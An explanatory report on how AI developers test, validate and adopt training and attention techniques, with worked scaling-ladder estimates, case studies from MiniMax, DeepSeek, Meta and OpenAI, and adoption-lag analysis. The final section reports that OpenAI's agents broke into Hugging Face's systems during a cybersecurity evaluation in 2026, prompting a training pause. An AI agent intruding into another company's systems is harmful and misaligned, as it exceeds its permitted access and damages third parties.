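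Engineers are still finding ways to speed up attention on the B200, sometimes with automated search, as in *AVO* (2026). *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) reported an average gain of 7.3 percent over FlashAttention-4, although one of the four kinds of pass tested became slightly slower. Nvidia's B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which relieves one of the bottlenecks that FlashAttention-4 was designed around.

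## How is a technique shown to work at frontier scale, and how long does that take?

Developers test a new technique on increasingly large models and use the results to predict how it will perform in the full training run. One round of tests can take little more than a week. But verification can take many months, because most published techniques fail when another team tries them, small gains are hard to tell from random variation, and some faults appear only in large models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used a kind of attention that needs less computation in its January 2025 model but had dropped it by October, after finding weaknesses that had not appeared in its small-scale tests.

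### How often published techniques fail a second test

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the best-known models used very few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why by building 51 variants of the same 223-million-parameter model at Google. They trained each on 34 billion tokens of web text, fine-tuned it on three tasks, and separately trained it to translate English into German. With few exceptions, the variants used the same settings as the ordinary Transformer.

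Only 15 of the 51 variants ended pretraining with a lower loss than the ordinary Transformer, and only ten beat it by more than 0.015. Five of those ten were gated activation functions, the family that includes SwiGLU. The others were RMSNorm, two mixture-of-experts designs and two methods that made training much slower.

| Change | Final loss | Score on SuperGLUE | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
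| None | 1.838 | 71.7 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.5 | 3.68 |
| Switch (mixture-of-experts) | 1.758 | 75.4 | 3.18 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 76.8 | 2.24 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.3 | 3.33 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.1 | 0.88 |

Tests on a fairly small model were enough to identify the changes that helped without slowing training much, such as SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts. Frontier developers later adopted these changes.

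A new design may need new settings, as new optimizers often do. To test this, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer over and over. Only two did better than the first attempt. The best reduced the loss at an early stage of training from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This is only one case, but the team also argued that a really useful change should work without much retuning. That is a sensible rule for a laboratory with dozens of candidates, though it will reject some good ones.

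Programming mistakes are another possible explanation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who answered all confirmed that it was correct. However, several of the successful changes were first developed in the codebase the team used. Techniques from elsewhere may depend on undocumented details of their original software.

### A scaling ladder with four rungs

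A scaling ladder is a series of test runs of growing size. Developers train the ordinary design and the new one at each size, or rung, and extrapolate the difference to the full run.

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with 256 billion parameters. It tests a new technique at four smaller sizes, with 20 tokens per parameter, on H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. The losses below are invented.

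| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Time per run | Loss, ordinary | Loss, new | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 8 | 40 minutes | 3.100 | 3.060 | 1.43 |
| 1 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 16 | 5 hours | 2.824 | 2.797 | 1.37 |
| 4 billion | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 64 | 21 hours | 2.611 | 2.593 | 1.31 |
| 16 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 128 | 7 days | 2.448 | 2.436 | 1.26 |

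The full run would take $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 56 days on 4,096 chips.

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. The ordinary losses in the table follow the curve

$$L(C) = 1.9 + a\,C^{-0.094}$$

where $C$ is compute, $a$ is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. (The curve resembles the one that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted to real Transformers.) The gain is then

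$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{old}} - 1.9}{L_{\text{new}} - 1.9}\right)^{1/0.094}$$

which for the smallest models is $(1.200/1.160)^{10.6} \approx 1.43$. The gain shrinks on every rung, and a straight line through the logarithms of the four gains predicts 1.16 for the full run.

This prediction is much less certain than it looks. Google's researchers trained their ordinary Transformer five times, and the losses had a standard deviation of 0.005. If each loss in the table has that much random error, the predicted gain could easily be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.4, so the laboratory would not know whether the technique helps. Training every model four times would narrow the range to between 1.05 and 1.28, and would take about 3 percent as much compute as the full run.

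A gain of 2 percent in compute is far harder to detect. It lowers the loss of the 16-billion-parameter model by only 0.001, a fifth of the standard deviation. Detecting this with reasonable confidence would take nearly 200 runs of each design and about one and a half times the compute of the full run. On the smallest rung, 40 runs of each design would be enough, and would take only 18 days on a single chip. But they would show only that the gain exists in a model a thousand times too small. (Large models probably vary less between runs than Google's small one did, in which case these figures are too pessimistic.)

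Many real gains may fall between these two cases. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. In the example, a 1.2-times gain lowers the loss on the top rung by 0.009, which a laboratory could detect with about three runs of each design.

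Stopping the runs early would save time but can give the wrong answer. The Google tests included transparent attention, which gives later parts of the model access to the outputs of all earlier layers. An eighth of the way through pretraining, its loss was almost identical to the ordinary Transformer's. By the end of pretraining its loss was clearly worse, and after fine-tuning it scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE.

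### Which steps have to wait for others

With enough chips, a laboratory could run all four rungs at the same time, but this would save only about a day because the largest model takes seven of the eight days. Starting with the smallest model is still worthwhile because developers can drop a technique that fails there without using the 900 chip-days that each of the largest test runs takes.

Repeating the test adds much more time. If the 16-billion-parameter model's loss suddenly jumps, as happened in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test of hyper-connections, engineers have to find the cause, change the design and train the model again. Each new attempt takes at least another week and can't start until the previous one has failed.

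Techniques also have to work together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a combined gain of 7.9x, just over a third of the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A laboratory that has tested ten techniques separately still has to test them in combination, and it can't choose the combination until it has the separate results.

Choosing settings can take as long as the tests themselves, because the best learning rate usually changes with the size of the model. Hyperparameter transfer reduces this work by letting engineers tune a small model and calculate the right settings for a large one. For example, Adam moves every entry of a weight matrix by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. Each output of a layer is a sum over its $n$ inputs, so one step can change that output by an amount proportional to $n\eta$. If engineers double the layer's width $n$, halving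 $\eta$ keeps the change the same. Similar rules apply to the other settings.

Greg Yang and colleagues published a set of such rules in 2022. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the larger model. In the ladder above, trying ten learning rates takes about 2 chip-days on the smallest rung and 9,000 on the largest. But a new technique may need a new rule. For example, Moonshot's engineers had to work out how to rescale Muon's updates.

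### Can small tests predict large ones?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguished two kinds of technique. Compute-independent ones help about equally at any scale. Compute-dependent ones help little in small models, or even do harm, and show their main benefits in large ones. They tested five techniques on GPT-2-style models of two sizes and measured how much sooner each version reached the loss of a model without any of them:

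| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) compared the combined gain of about 3.5 with gains of 10 to 50 for advances that need scale. He concluded that developers could not find and confirm the most valuable techniques without large amounts of compute.

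The experiments support this only weakly. The gain of 3.5 halves when the model is only about twice as large, so it is not independent of scale. FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention, so its true gain is 1, and the measured 1.06 gives some idea of the random error. The figures for sparse attention are also inconsistent. The larger model reached a lower loss with sparse attention than without it (3.418 against 3.542), so the gain should be above 1 by the paper's definition.

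The larger gains come from the literature, mainly from the 2017 Transformer paper. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the smaller Transformer needed $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to match a rival that needed $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, about 23 times as much. The larger Transformer used $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and matched a system that needed 52 times as much. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed could do the larger run in 16 hours.

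Critics of Josephson's essay pointed out that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention were all first shown to work in tiny experiments. In their view, it doesn't matter much if a technique helps more at large scale, as long as researchers can predict this from careful small tests. They also objected that multi-query attention was never meant to lower the loss. It saves memory when a model generates text, and in the original tests it cut the decoder's time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. An engineer can work out most of the memory saving for a larger model on paper.

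*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has evidence for both sides. Undoing four later improvements to the Transformer made it less efficient by roughly the same factor at every size tested, so small tests would have been a good guide to how much those improvements helped larger models. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with size, but the researchers detected that growth in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and their extrapolation to 2017 came within about 30 percent of an earlier estimate that used a different method. The growth therefore supports Josephson less than it first seems to. The researchers also warn that a technique could hurt small models and still help large ones.

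A ladder can also give the wrong answer. In 2020 OpenAI researchers fitted a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between more parameters and more data. The rule put too much of the budget into parameters, partly because the models were small and partly because the fit left out some of their parameters. DeepMind corrected this with the Chinchilla scaling laws in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

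The critics seem to be right about loss. OpenAI reports that it predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and MiniMax had trouble with abilities that its small tests did not measure.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

In ordinary attention, the work for each new token grows with the length of the text before it. Linear attention avoids this by leaving out the softmax. With queries, keys and values as rows, it computes

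$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

so the model keeps a single matrix $S_t$ in place of all the earlier keys and values. If each vector has 128 numbers, $S_t$ has 16,384 entries however long the text is, while the keys and values of a million tokens come to 256 million numbers. The model has to squeeze everything it has read into that matrix, so it plausibly loses some details.

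MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, alternated between layers of full attention and layers that used a form of linear attention. On standard tests, including MMLU and a set of mathematics problems, such hybrids looked as good as models with full attention. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the company's June model kept the design and could process a million tokens, eight times as many as DeepSeek's R1. In October the company released M2, which uses full attention in every layer.

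Sun, the head of pretraining for M2, explained the change in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* He wrote that larger hybrid models were clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts. His team devised tests for this weakness that needed less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they could not be sure the tests would still be reliable at a larger scale. Measuring performance on harder tasks also takes far more compute, and changing the training data can reverse a result. Reinforcement learning on M1 had exposed serious problems with numerical precision in linear attention.

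For M2 the company also tested sliding windows, which let some layers see only nearby tokens. Engineers took a model that had begun training with full attention, converted it, and continued pretraining, in various configurations, for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
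| Mathematics problems | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with the help of a long prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A laboratory that ran only the first three tests would have approved the sliding-window design, which needs less compute. After fine-tuning, the sliding-window versions had mixed results on shorter tasks and did significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens.

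Xiaomi's developers reached the opposite conclusion a few months later. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding windows matched or beat full attention once each attention head had a learned "sink", an extra term $s$ in the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{e^{s} + \sum_{j'} e^{a_{ij'}}}$$

The weights no longer have to add up to 1, so a head can ignore every token in its window if none is useful. Two tokens that both score 0 would normally get a weight of 0.5 each, but with $s = 2$ they get 0.11 each.

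MiniMax had tried a different kind of sink, extra tokens at the start of the text, and Sun denied that sinks were the problem. He thought that a model learns early in pretraining which attention heads should attend to distant tokens, and that later training can hardly change this. Converting a half-trained model saved compute, but if he is right, it was an unfair test of sliding windows. The two companies' models differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle the question.

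Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on more efficient attention, but some readers took the company's decision as proof that such attention does not work. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a researcher whose team was building hybrid models, objected that MiniMax had never claimed this.

By June 2026 MiniMax had released M3, which again does without full attention. For each token, a small extra component scores earlier blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16, and ordinary softmax attention runs only on those. Unlike linear attention, this design does not compress the text into a matrix of fixed size. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* by training a 109-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the data for M2, and comparing it with a full-attention model of the same size. The two models scored about the same on benchmarks,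 and the new design needed 28 times less computation for attention at a context length of a million tokens.

MiniMax took about nine months to go from its first hybrid to full attention, and about eight more to find a replacement it trusted.

### The test runs before GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (27 February 2025) introduced GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model so far. Team members discussed its development in a video that April. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, they did several large test runs before the final run. Researchers and systems engineers worked together from the beginning, and hardware limits influenced the model's architecture.

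The test runs had to check the software as well as the model. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same stack as GPT-4, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about the model. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, so a run on 128 chips would miss them. In the ladder above, a fifth rung with 64 billion parameters would use a sixteenth of the full run's compute and take two weeks on 1,024 chips. OpenAI still had to improve performance during the final run, despite its large tests.

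GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4, and the test runs, the final run and post-training probably took up much of that time. It cost $75 per million input tokens, 15 times as much as GPT-4o. *GPT 4.5* argues that the model did not justify its cost and calls it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. The second claim goes too far, because scaling laws predict loss, and a model can reach the predicted loss without being worth 15 times the price to its users. OpenAI could not have learned from test runs that measure only loss whether users would find the model worth its price.

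## What does it take to build a technique into training and serving systems?

Techniques that affect more of the system take more work to build in, but they do not reliably take longer to adopt. Multi-query attention required deleting only one letter from a program, yet it took 29 months to reach Google's PaLM, where at first it used more memory than ordinary attention would have. Training with 8-bit numbers required a new generation of chips and new kernels, and it reached a leading open-weight model 33 months after Nvidia announced the chips.

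### Six parts of the system

Developers rarely say how long their engineers spent on one technique, so most of the times below are rough limits based on public dates.

| Part | What engineers have to do | Time it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | redefine a component | hours or days for a simple change |
| Kernels | write or adapt one for each kind of chip | about 6 months for FlashAttention to reach the main libraries |
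| Parallel training | divide the work and the communication among chips differently | probably weeks to months |
| Checkpoints (saved parameters) | convert a finished model, or train a new one | about 2 days of training for a 70-billion-parameter model, or a new pretraining run |
| Serving software | change how chips store and process users' texts | up to 7 months for PaLM |
| Chips | wait for hardware that supports the operation | about 2 years between Nvidia's generations |

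Much of this work can overlap, but nobody can finish a kernel for an instruction that no chip has yet.

### How much memory attention needs

When a model generates text, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Serving software stores the keys and values of those earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The chip still has to read the whole cache for every new token, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle meanwhile.

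With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the cache needs

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times 2\ \text{bytes}$$

per token, where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 32 query heads of size 128, which share 8 key-value heads, according to *RefineKV* (2026). Full attention would give every query head its own keys and values, while multi-query attention would give them all a single set. For texts of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, the three designs compare as follows:

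| Design | Key-value heads | Per token | One text | 32 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 32 | 524 KB | 68.7 GB | 2,199 GB |
| Grouped-query | 8 | 131 KB | 17.2 GB | 550 GB |
| Multi-query | 1 | 16 KB | 2.1 GB | 69 GB |

The model's parameters take up about 16 GB, and with full attention a single long text would need over four times that much memory.

### One letter and 29 months

*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, November 2019) introduced multi-query attention, which made text generation much faster. Shazeer's code labelled each dimension of an array with a letter, and the change removed the "h", for heads, from the keys and values. He widened the feed-forward layers to keep the number of parameters the same. Each of his translation models took about two hours to train. On a language-modelling test, perplexity rose only slightly, from 29.9 to 30.2.

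PaLM, in April 2022, was the first frontier model known to use the technique. Google must have known about it, since Noam Shazeer was also one of PaLM's authors. A likely reason for the wait is that few companies were serving very large models to many users in 2020, and the cache matters most for large models, long texts and many simultaneous users. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) calculated that a model with over 500 billion parameters and full attention would need 3 terabytes of cache for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens, three times the memory needed for its parameters.

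Multi-query attention did not save PaLM any memory at first, because engineers usually divide attention among chips by head. In a version of PaLM with full attention on 64 chips, each chip stores one key and one value of size 128, or 256 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-query attention has only one key-value head, so every chip needs a copy of it. PaLM's heads are also twice as large as in that version, so each chip stores 512 numbers.

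Pope and colleagues divided the cache by text instead, so that each chip stored the whole cache for a few texts. The table shows the longest texts that 64 chips could handle with 30 percent of their memory set aside for the cache.

| Design | Longest text, with 128 at once |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 1,320 tokens |
| Multi-query, divided by head | 660 tokens |
| Multi-query, divided by text | 43,000 tokens |

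The chips then have to exchange data for each new token, but the amount is tiny compared with the cache. The paper appeared seven months after PaLM, though Google's engineers may well have used the new arrangement earlier.

### Grouped-query attention and conversion

Multi-query attention was also unstable in training. Ainslie and colleagues trained several models with it from scratch, and all had frequent loss spikes and diverged as soon as they were fine-tuned on long inputs. They designed grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key-value head.

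Meta used grouped-query attention in the larger Llama 2 models within about eight weeks of its publication. These models have eight key-value heads, and Meta served them on eight chips, so each chip could hold one head. With multi-query attention, Meta would have had to copy the single head to all eight chips, which takes as much memory as grouped-query attention. Meta considered dividing the cache among the chips by text, as Google had done, but that can complicate the service and works only when there are more texts than chips. In Meta's speed tests, a 30-billion-parameter model with full attention ran out of memory on a batch of 128 texts of about 2,000 tokens each, while the multi-query and grouped-query versions kept working.

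To convert a finished model, Ainslie's team averaged the matrices that produce the keys within each group $G$ of heads,

$$\bar W_K = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{h \in G} W_K^{(h)}$$

and did the same for the values. Averaging worked better than keeping one of the original heads or starting from random numbers. They then continued pretraining for 5 percent of the original number of steps, which took about 600 chip-days for their largest model, a version of T5.

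| Design | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Multi-query, converted | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| Grouped-query, converted | 0.28 | 47.1 |

The grouped-query model worked reasonably well before the extra training, but the multi-query model did not. Extending that training to 10 percent added little.

For the largest Llama 2 model, 5 percent of the original training is about 86,000 chip-hours. That would take 43 hours on 2,000 chips, while a new run would take 36 days. Ainslie's team did not test whether a model trained with grouped-query attention from the start would have been better. Conversion does not always work this well, as MiniMax found with sliding windows. It probably takes little compute only when the new design can reuse most of what the model learned with the old one.

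### Latent and sparse attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, from May 2024, keeps separate keys and values for every head but stores them in compressed form. For a token $x_t$, the model saves only a short vector $c_t$, from which it could rebuild the keys and values of each head $h$:

$$c_t = W_D x_t, \qquad k_t^{(h)} = W_K^{(h)} c_t, \qquad v_t^{(h)} = W_V^{(h)} c_t$$

In practice the serving software does not need to rebuild the keys, because

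$$q^\top \big(W_K^{(h)} c_t\big) = \big(W_K^{(h)\top} q\big)^\top c_t.$$

DeepSeek's model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. Rotary embeddings interfere with this shortcut because they rotate each key by a different angle, so the model also stores a small extra key for the position.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention. Llama's cache is about seven times larger partly because the model has about twice as many layers. Within one layer, Llama stores 2,048 numbers per token, about 3.6 times DeepSeek-V3's 576.

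Moonshot's Kimi K2 used latent attention in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek-V2, and needed QK-Clip as a result.

DeepSeek's sparse attention followed in September 2025, in an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2. As lambpetros explains, each token attends to only $k$ selected earlier tokens, so for a text of length $L$ the work grows as $L \times k$ instead of $L^2$. With $k$ at 2,048, the last token of a 128,000-token text attends to about one in 60 of the tokens before it. The model still stores all of them, since a later token may attend to any of them. DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model through further training. Z.ai adopted it in GLM-5 about five months later, and MiniMax's M3 used a related design in June 2026.

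### Training with 8-bit numbers

Reducing numbers from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory they need and in theory doubles the speed of matrix multiplication. Researchers had published 8-bit training schemes by 2019. Nvidia announced the H100, its first data-centre chip with 8-bit floating-point multiplication, in March 2022, and more papers on 8-bit formats appeared that year. DeepSeek-V3, which used 8-bit floating-point numbers for most of the matrix multiplication in its training, came out in December 2024.

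The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls DeepSeek-V3 the first successful use of 8-bit floating-point training at industrial scale. But Inflection had reported in November 2023 that it trained its closed Inflection-2 model in mixed 8-bit precision on 5,000 H100s. The lag is 33 months if measured to DeepSeek-V3 and 20 months if measured to Inflection-2. Inflection published few details, so other developers could learn little from its method.

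The main difficulty is that 8-bit numbers cover a limited range. In the format DeepSeek used, the largest number is 448 and the smallest above zero is 1/512. Software therefore multiplies a whole matrix by a scaling factor that brings its largest entry to 448. If the largest entry is 1,000, an entry of 0.002 becomes 0.0009 and rounds to zero.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using a separate scaling factor for every 128 activations (the numbers passing through the network) and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters. An outlier in one group therefore no longer affects how numbers in other groups are stored. For example, if the largest number in a group is 0.01, an entry of 0.002 is stored as 0.00196.

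The H800, the version of the H100 that DeepSeek used, also lost precision when adding up the products of 8-bit multiplication, because it kept only about 14 bits of the running total. A total just under 1,000 could change only in steps of about 0.06, so smaller amounts were lost. In a test that added up 4,096 products for each result, the error reached nearly 2 percent. To limit this error, DeepSeek's kernels moved the partial sum to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products.

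DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision, including attention, normalization and the routers that choose experts. An earlier method, FP8-LM, had cut training memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 6. DeepSeek was more cautious, storing the optimizer's running averages in 16 bits and the main copy of the parameters in 32.

To check the result, the engineers trained two models in both 8-bit and 16-bit precision on about a trillion tokens. The larger model was about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so each of its runs took about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 4 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-V3. The 8-bit and 16-bit losses stayed within 0.25 percent of each other. For a loss of 2, that is a difference of at most 0.005, which equals the standard deviation between Google's identical runs.

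*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes the need for custom kernels as evidence that earlier 8-bit methods were not stable enough to save money. None of the methods it reviews used scaling groups as small as DeepSeek's. The paper's inference is plausible, but DeepSeek may also have added more safeguards than it needed, because a failed run would have cost far more than the extra engineering.

Some of this work made up for features the hardware lacked. DeepSeek asked chip makers for more precise sums and built-in support for small scaling groups. Nvidia had already announced the latter for its Blackwell chips.

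Blackwell also supports 4-bit numbers, where scaling matters even more. A common 4-bit format can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Any entry smaller than about 1/24 of the largest in its group rounds to zero. In September 2025 Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4 bits, with results close to those of 8-bit training. The run used about a fifth as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia used the format again for Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model released in March 2026. Neither was a frontier model, and closed laboratories seldom disclose their number formats.

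### Does touching more of the system mean a longer lag?

The table leaves out checkpoints, because nearly every change to a model's design requires new or converted parameters.

| Technique | Parts affected | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | model code | 2 (Llama 2) |
| SwiGLU | model code | 26 (PaLM) |
| FlashAttention | kernels | 9 (LLaMA) |
| Multi-query attention | model code, serving | 29 (PaLM) |
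| DeepSeek's sparse attention | model code, kernels, serving | 5 (GLM-5) |
| Latent attention | model code, kernels, serving | 14 (Kimi K2) |
| 8-bit training | kernels, parallel training, chips | 33 (DeepSeek-V3, from the H100's announcement) |
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | model code, kernels, parallel training, serving | 85 (Gemini 1.5) |

The last two rows fit the idea that deeper changes take longer, but the other six show no such pattern. SwiGLU needed a few lines of code and took five times as long as sparse attention, which needed new kernels and new serving software. lambpetros groups large-scale sparse attention with changes that take about three years to become standard. GLM-5 is only one early adopter, so it doesn't contradict this estimate, but it shows that another laboratory could do the work much sooner.

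The number of parts a technique changes also depends on the developer's existing system. Multi-query attention required a new way of dividing the cache across PaLM's 64 chips, but would have required none on a single chip. Grouped-query attention suited Meta's eight-chip servers so well that it required few changes to the serving software.

Earlier work by others can shorten a lag considerably. Grouped-query attention was adopted quickly partly because work on multi-query attention had already shown that heads could share keys and values. The lag to Llama 2 is 44 months if counted from the multi-query attention paper. Z.ai and Moonshot could study DeepSeek's published models and code before building their own versions, whereas DeepSeek had to write much of its 8-bit software itself. A laboratory can probably estimate its own integration time better from the number of parts that still lack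 working public code than from the total number of parts the technique affects.

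## How long must a technique wait for the next training run, and does the wait slow progress?

A technique that must be in place before pretraining waits about nine months on average if the developer trains a new base model every six months, and about a year if it trains one every twelve months. The wait makes every improvement arrive later, but does not by itself reduce how many arrive each year. The wait does more harm once AI models do the research that improves their successors, because each late improvement then delays those that would have built on it.

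### The average wait

Developers stop changing a model's design some time before pretraining, so that they can test the final combination and prepare the software. Suppose they freeze a new design every $P$ months and start pretraining $F$ months later. Pretraining lasts $D$ months, and post-training and testing last another $R$. A technique that becomes ready just before a freeze gets in at once, while one that just misses it waits almost $P$ months. If techniques become ready at random times, the average is half of $P$, and the average wait from ready to released is

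$$W = \frac{P}{2} + F + D + R.$$

If a freeze happens every 6 months and is followed by 1 month of preparation, a 3-month run and 2 months of post-training and tests, the average wait $W$ is $3 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 9$ months, where the first 3 is the average wait for the next freeze. Individual techniques wait between 6 and 12 months. If a freeze happens every 12 months instead, the average wait is 12 months and the range is 6 to 18.

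Finishing a technique one month sooner usually does not change its release date. If freezes are six months apart, the technique has a one-in-six chance of getting into an earlier run, which would bring its release forward by six months. The average saving is therefore still one month.

Irregular schedules make the average wait longer. If the gaps between freezes alternate between 3 and 9 months, the average gap is still 6, but three quarters of techniques become ready during a long gap. The average wait for a freeze is then

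$$\frac{3}{4} \times 4.5 + \frac{1}{4} \times 1.5 = 3.75\ \text{months}$$

instead of 3. On the other hand, engineers usually know when the next freeze is coming and presumably hurry to meet it, so fewer techniques become ready just after one than the formula assumes.

### How often do developers train a new base model?

Freeze dates are almost never public, so the table uses the time between releases as a stand-in.

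| Developer | Releases with a new base model | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | LLaMA (February 2023), Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3 (April 2024), Llama 4 (April 2025) | 5, 9, 12 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), DeepSeek-V4 (by June 2026) | 7, up to 18 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025), M2 (October 2025) | 9 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025), Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 12 |

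The seven gaps average about 10 months. A technique that became ready at a random time would have waited about 6 months on average for the next freeze, compared with 5 if the gaps were equal. With the other three numbers from the example unchanged, the whole wait is about a year.

Developers released many other models in 2025 and 2026 without training a new base model. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, and later V3.1 and V3.2, on DeepSeek-V3's base model. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2's base model on about 15 trillion more tokens. Counting every release as a chance to change the architecture would therefore make the wait for such a change look much shorter than it is.

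Closed laboratories rarely reveal whether a release has a new base model. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, probably has one. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it built Astra on its largest training run yet, with more than 100,000 GPUs. The run could in principle include a lot of reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

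The time between pretraining and release also varies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent seven months on further work and testing before releasing it in March 2023. If the run took three months and OpenAI froze the design a month before it started (both durations are guesses), an architectural change had to be ready by about April 2022, eleven months before the release. Meta released Llama 2 in the same month that its training ended.

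### Ways round the wait

A developer can apply a new post-training method to a base model it already has. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and released it in January 2025, a month after V3. For a comparable new base model, pretraining alone would have taken about two months.

Continued pretraining can change more, such as by updating a model's knowledge or training it on longer texts or a different mixture of data. It can sometimes also change the kind of attention a model uses, as when DeepSeek added sparse attention to a finished model. Conversion to grouped-query attention took only about 5 percent of the original pretraining compute, but larger changes take more. In 2022 Google researchers turned dense T5 models into mixture-of-experts models by copying each feed-forward layer into several experts, and the further training took about half as much compute as the original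 pretraining.

None of these methods can recover compute already spent. Muon and 8-bit training are valuable mainly because they make pretraining cheaper, so they are of little use once pretraining is over. A converted model may also keep patterns learned in its original training, which Sun suspected was the problem with MiniMax's sliding windows. Changing the number of layers or the tokenizer is possible but awkward, because most of the parameters were trained to work with the original setup.

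The waiting-time formula still applies to these shortcuts, with smaller numbers. If a laboratory starts a new round of post-training every two months, and each round takes a month to run and another month to test, a new technique waits 3 months on average.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Post-training can also be held up. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The first restrictions began on 20 July,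 so the run was on hold for at most 39 days.

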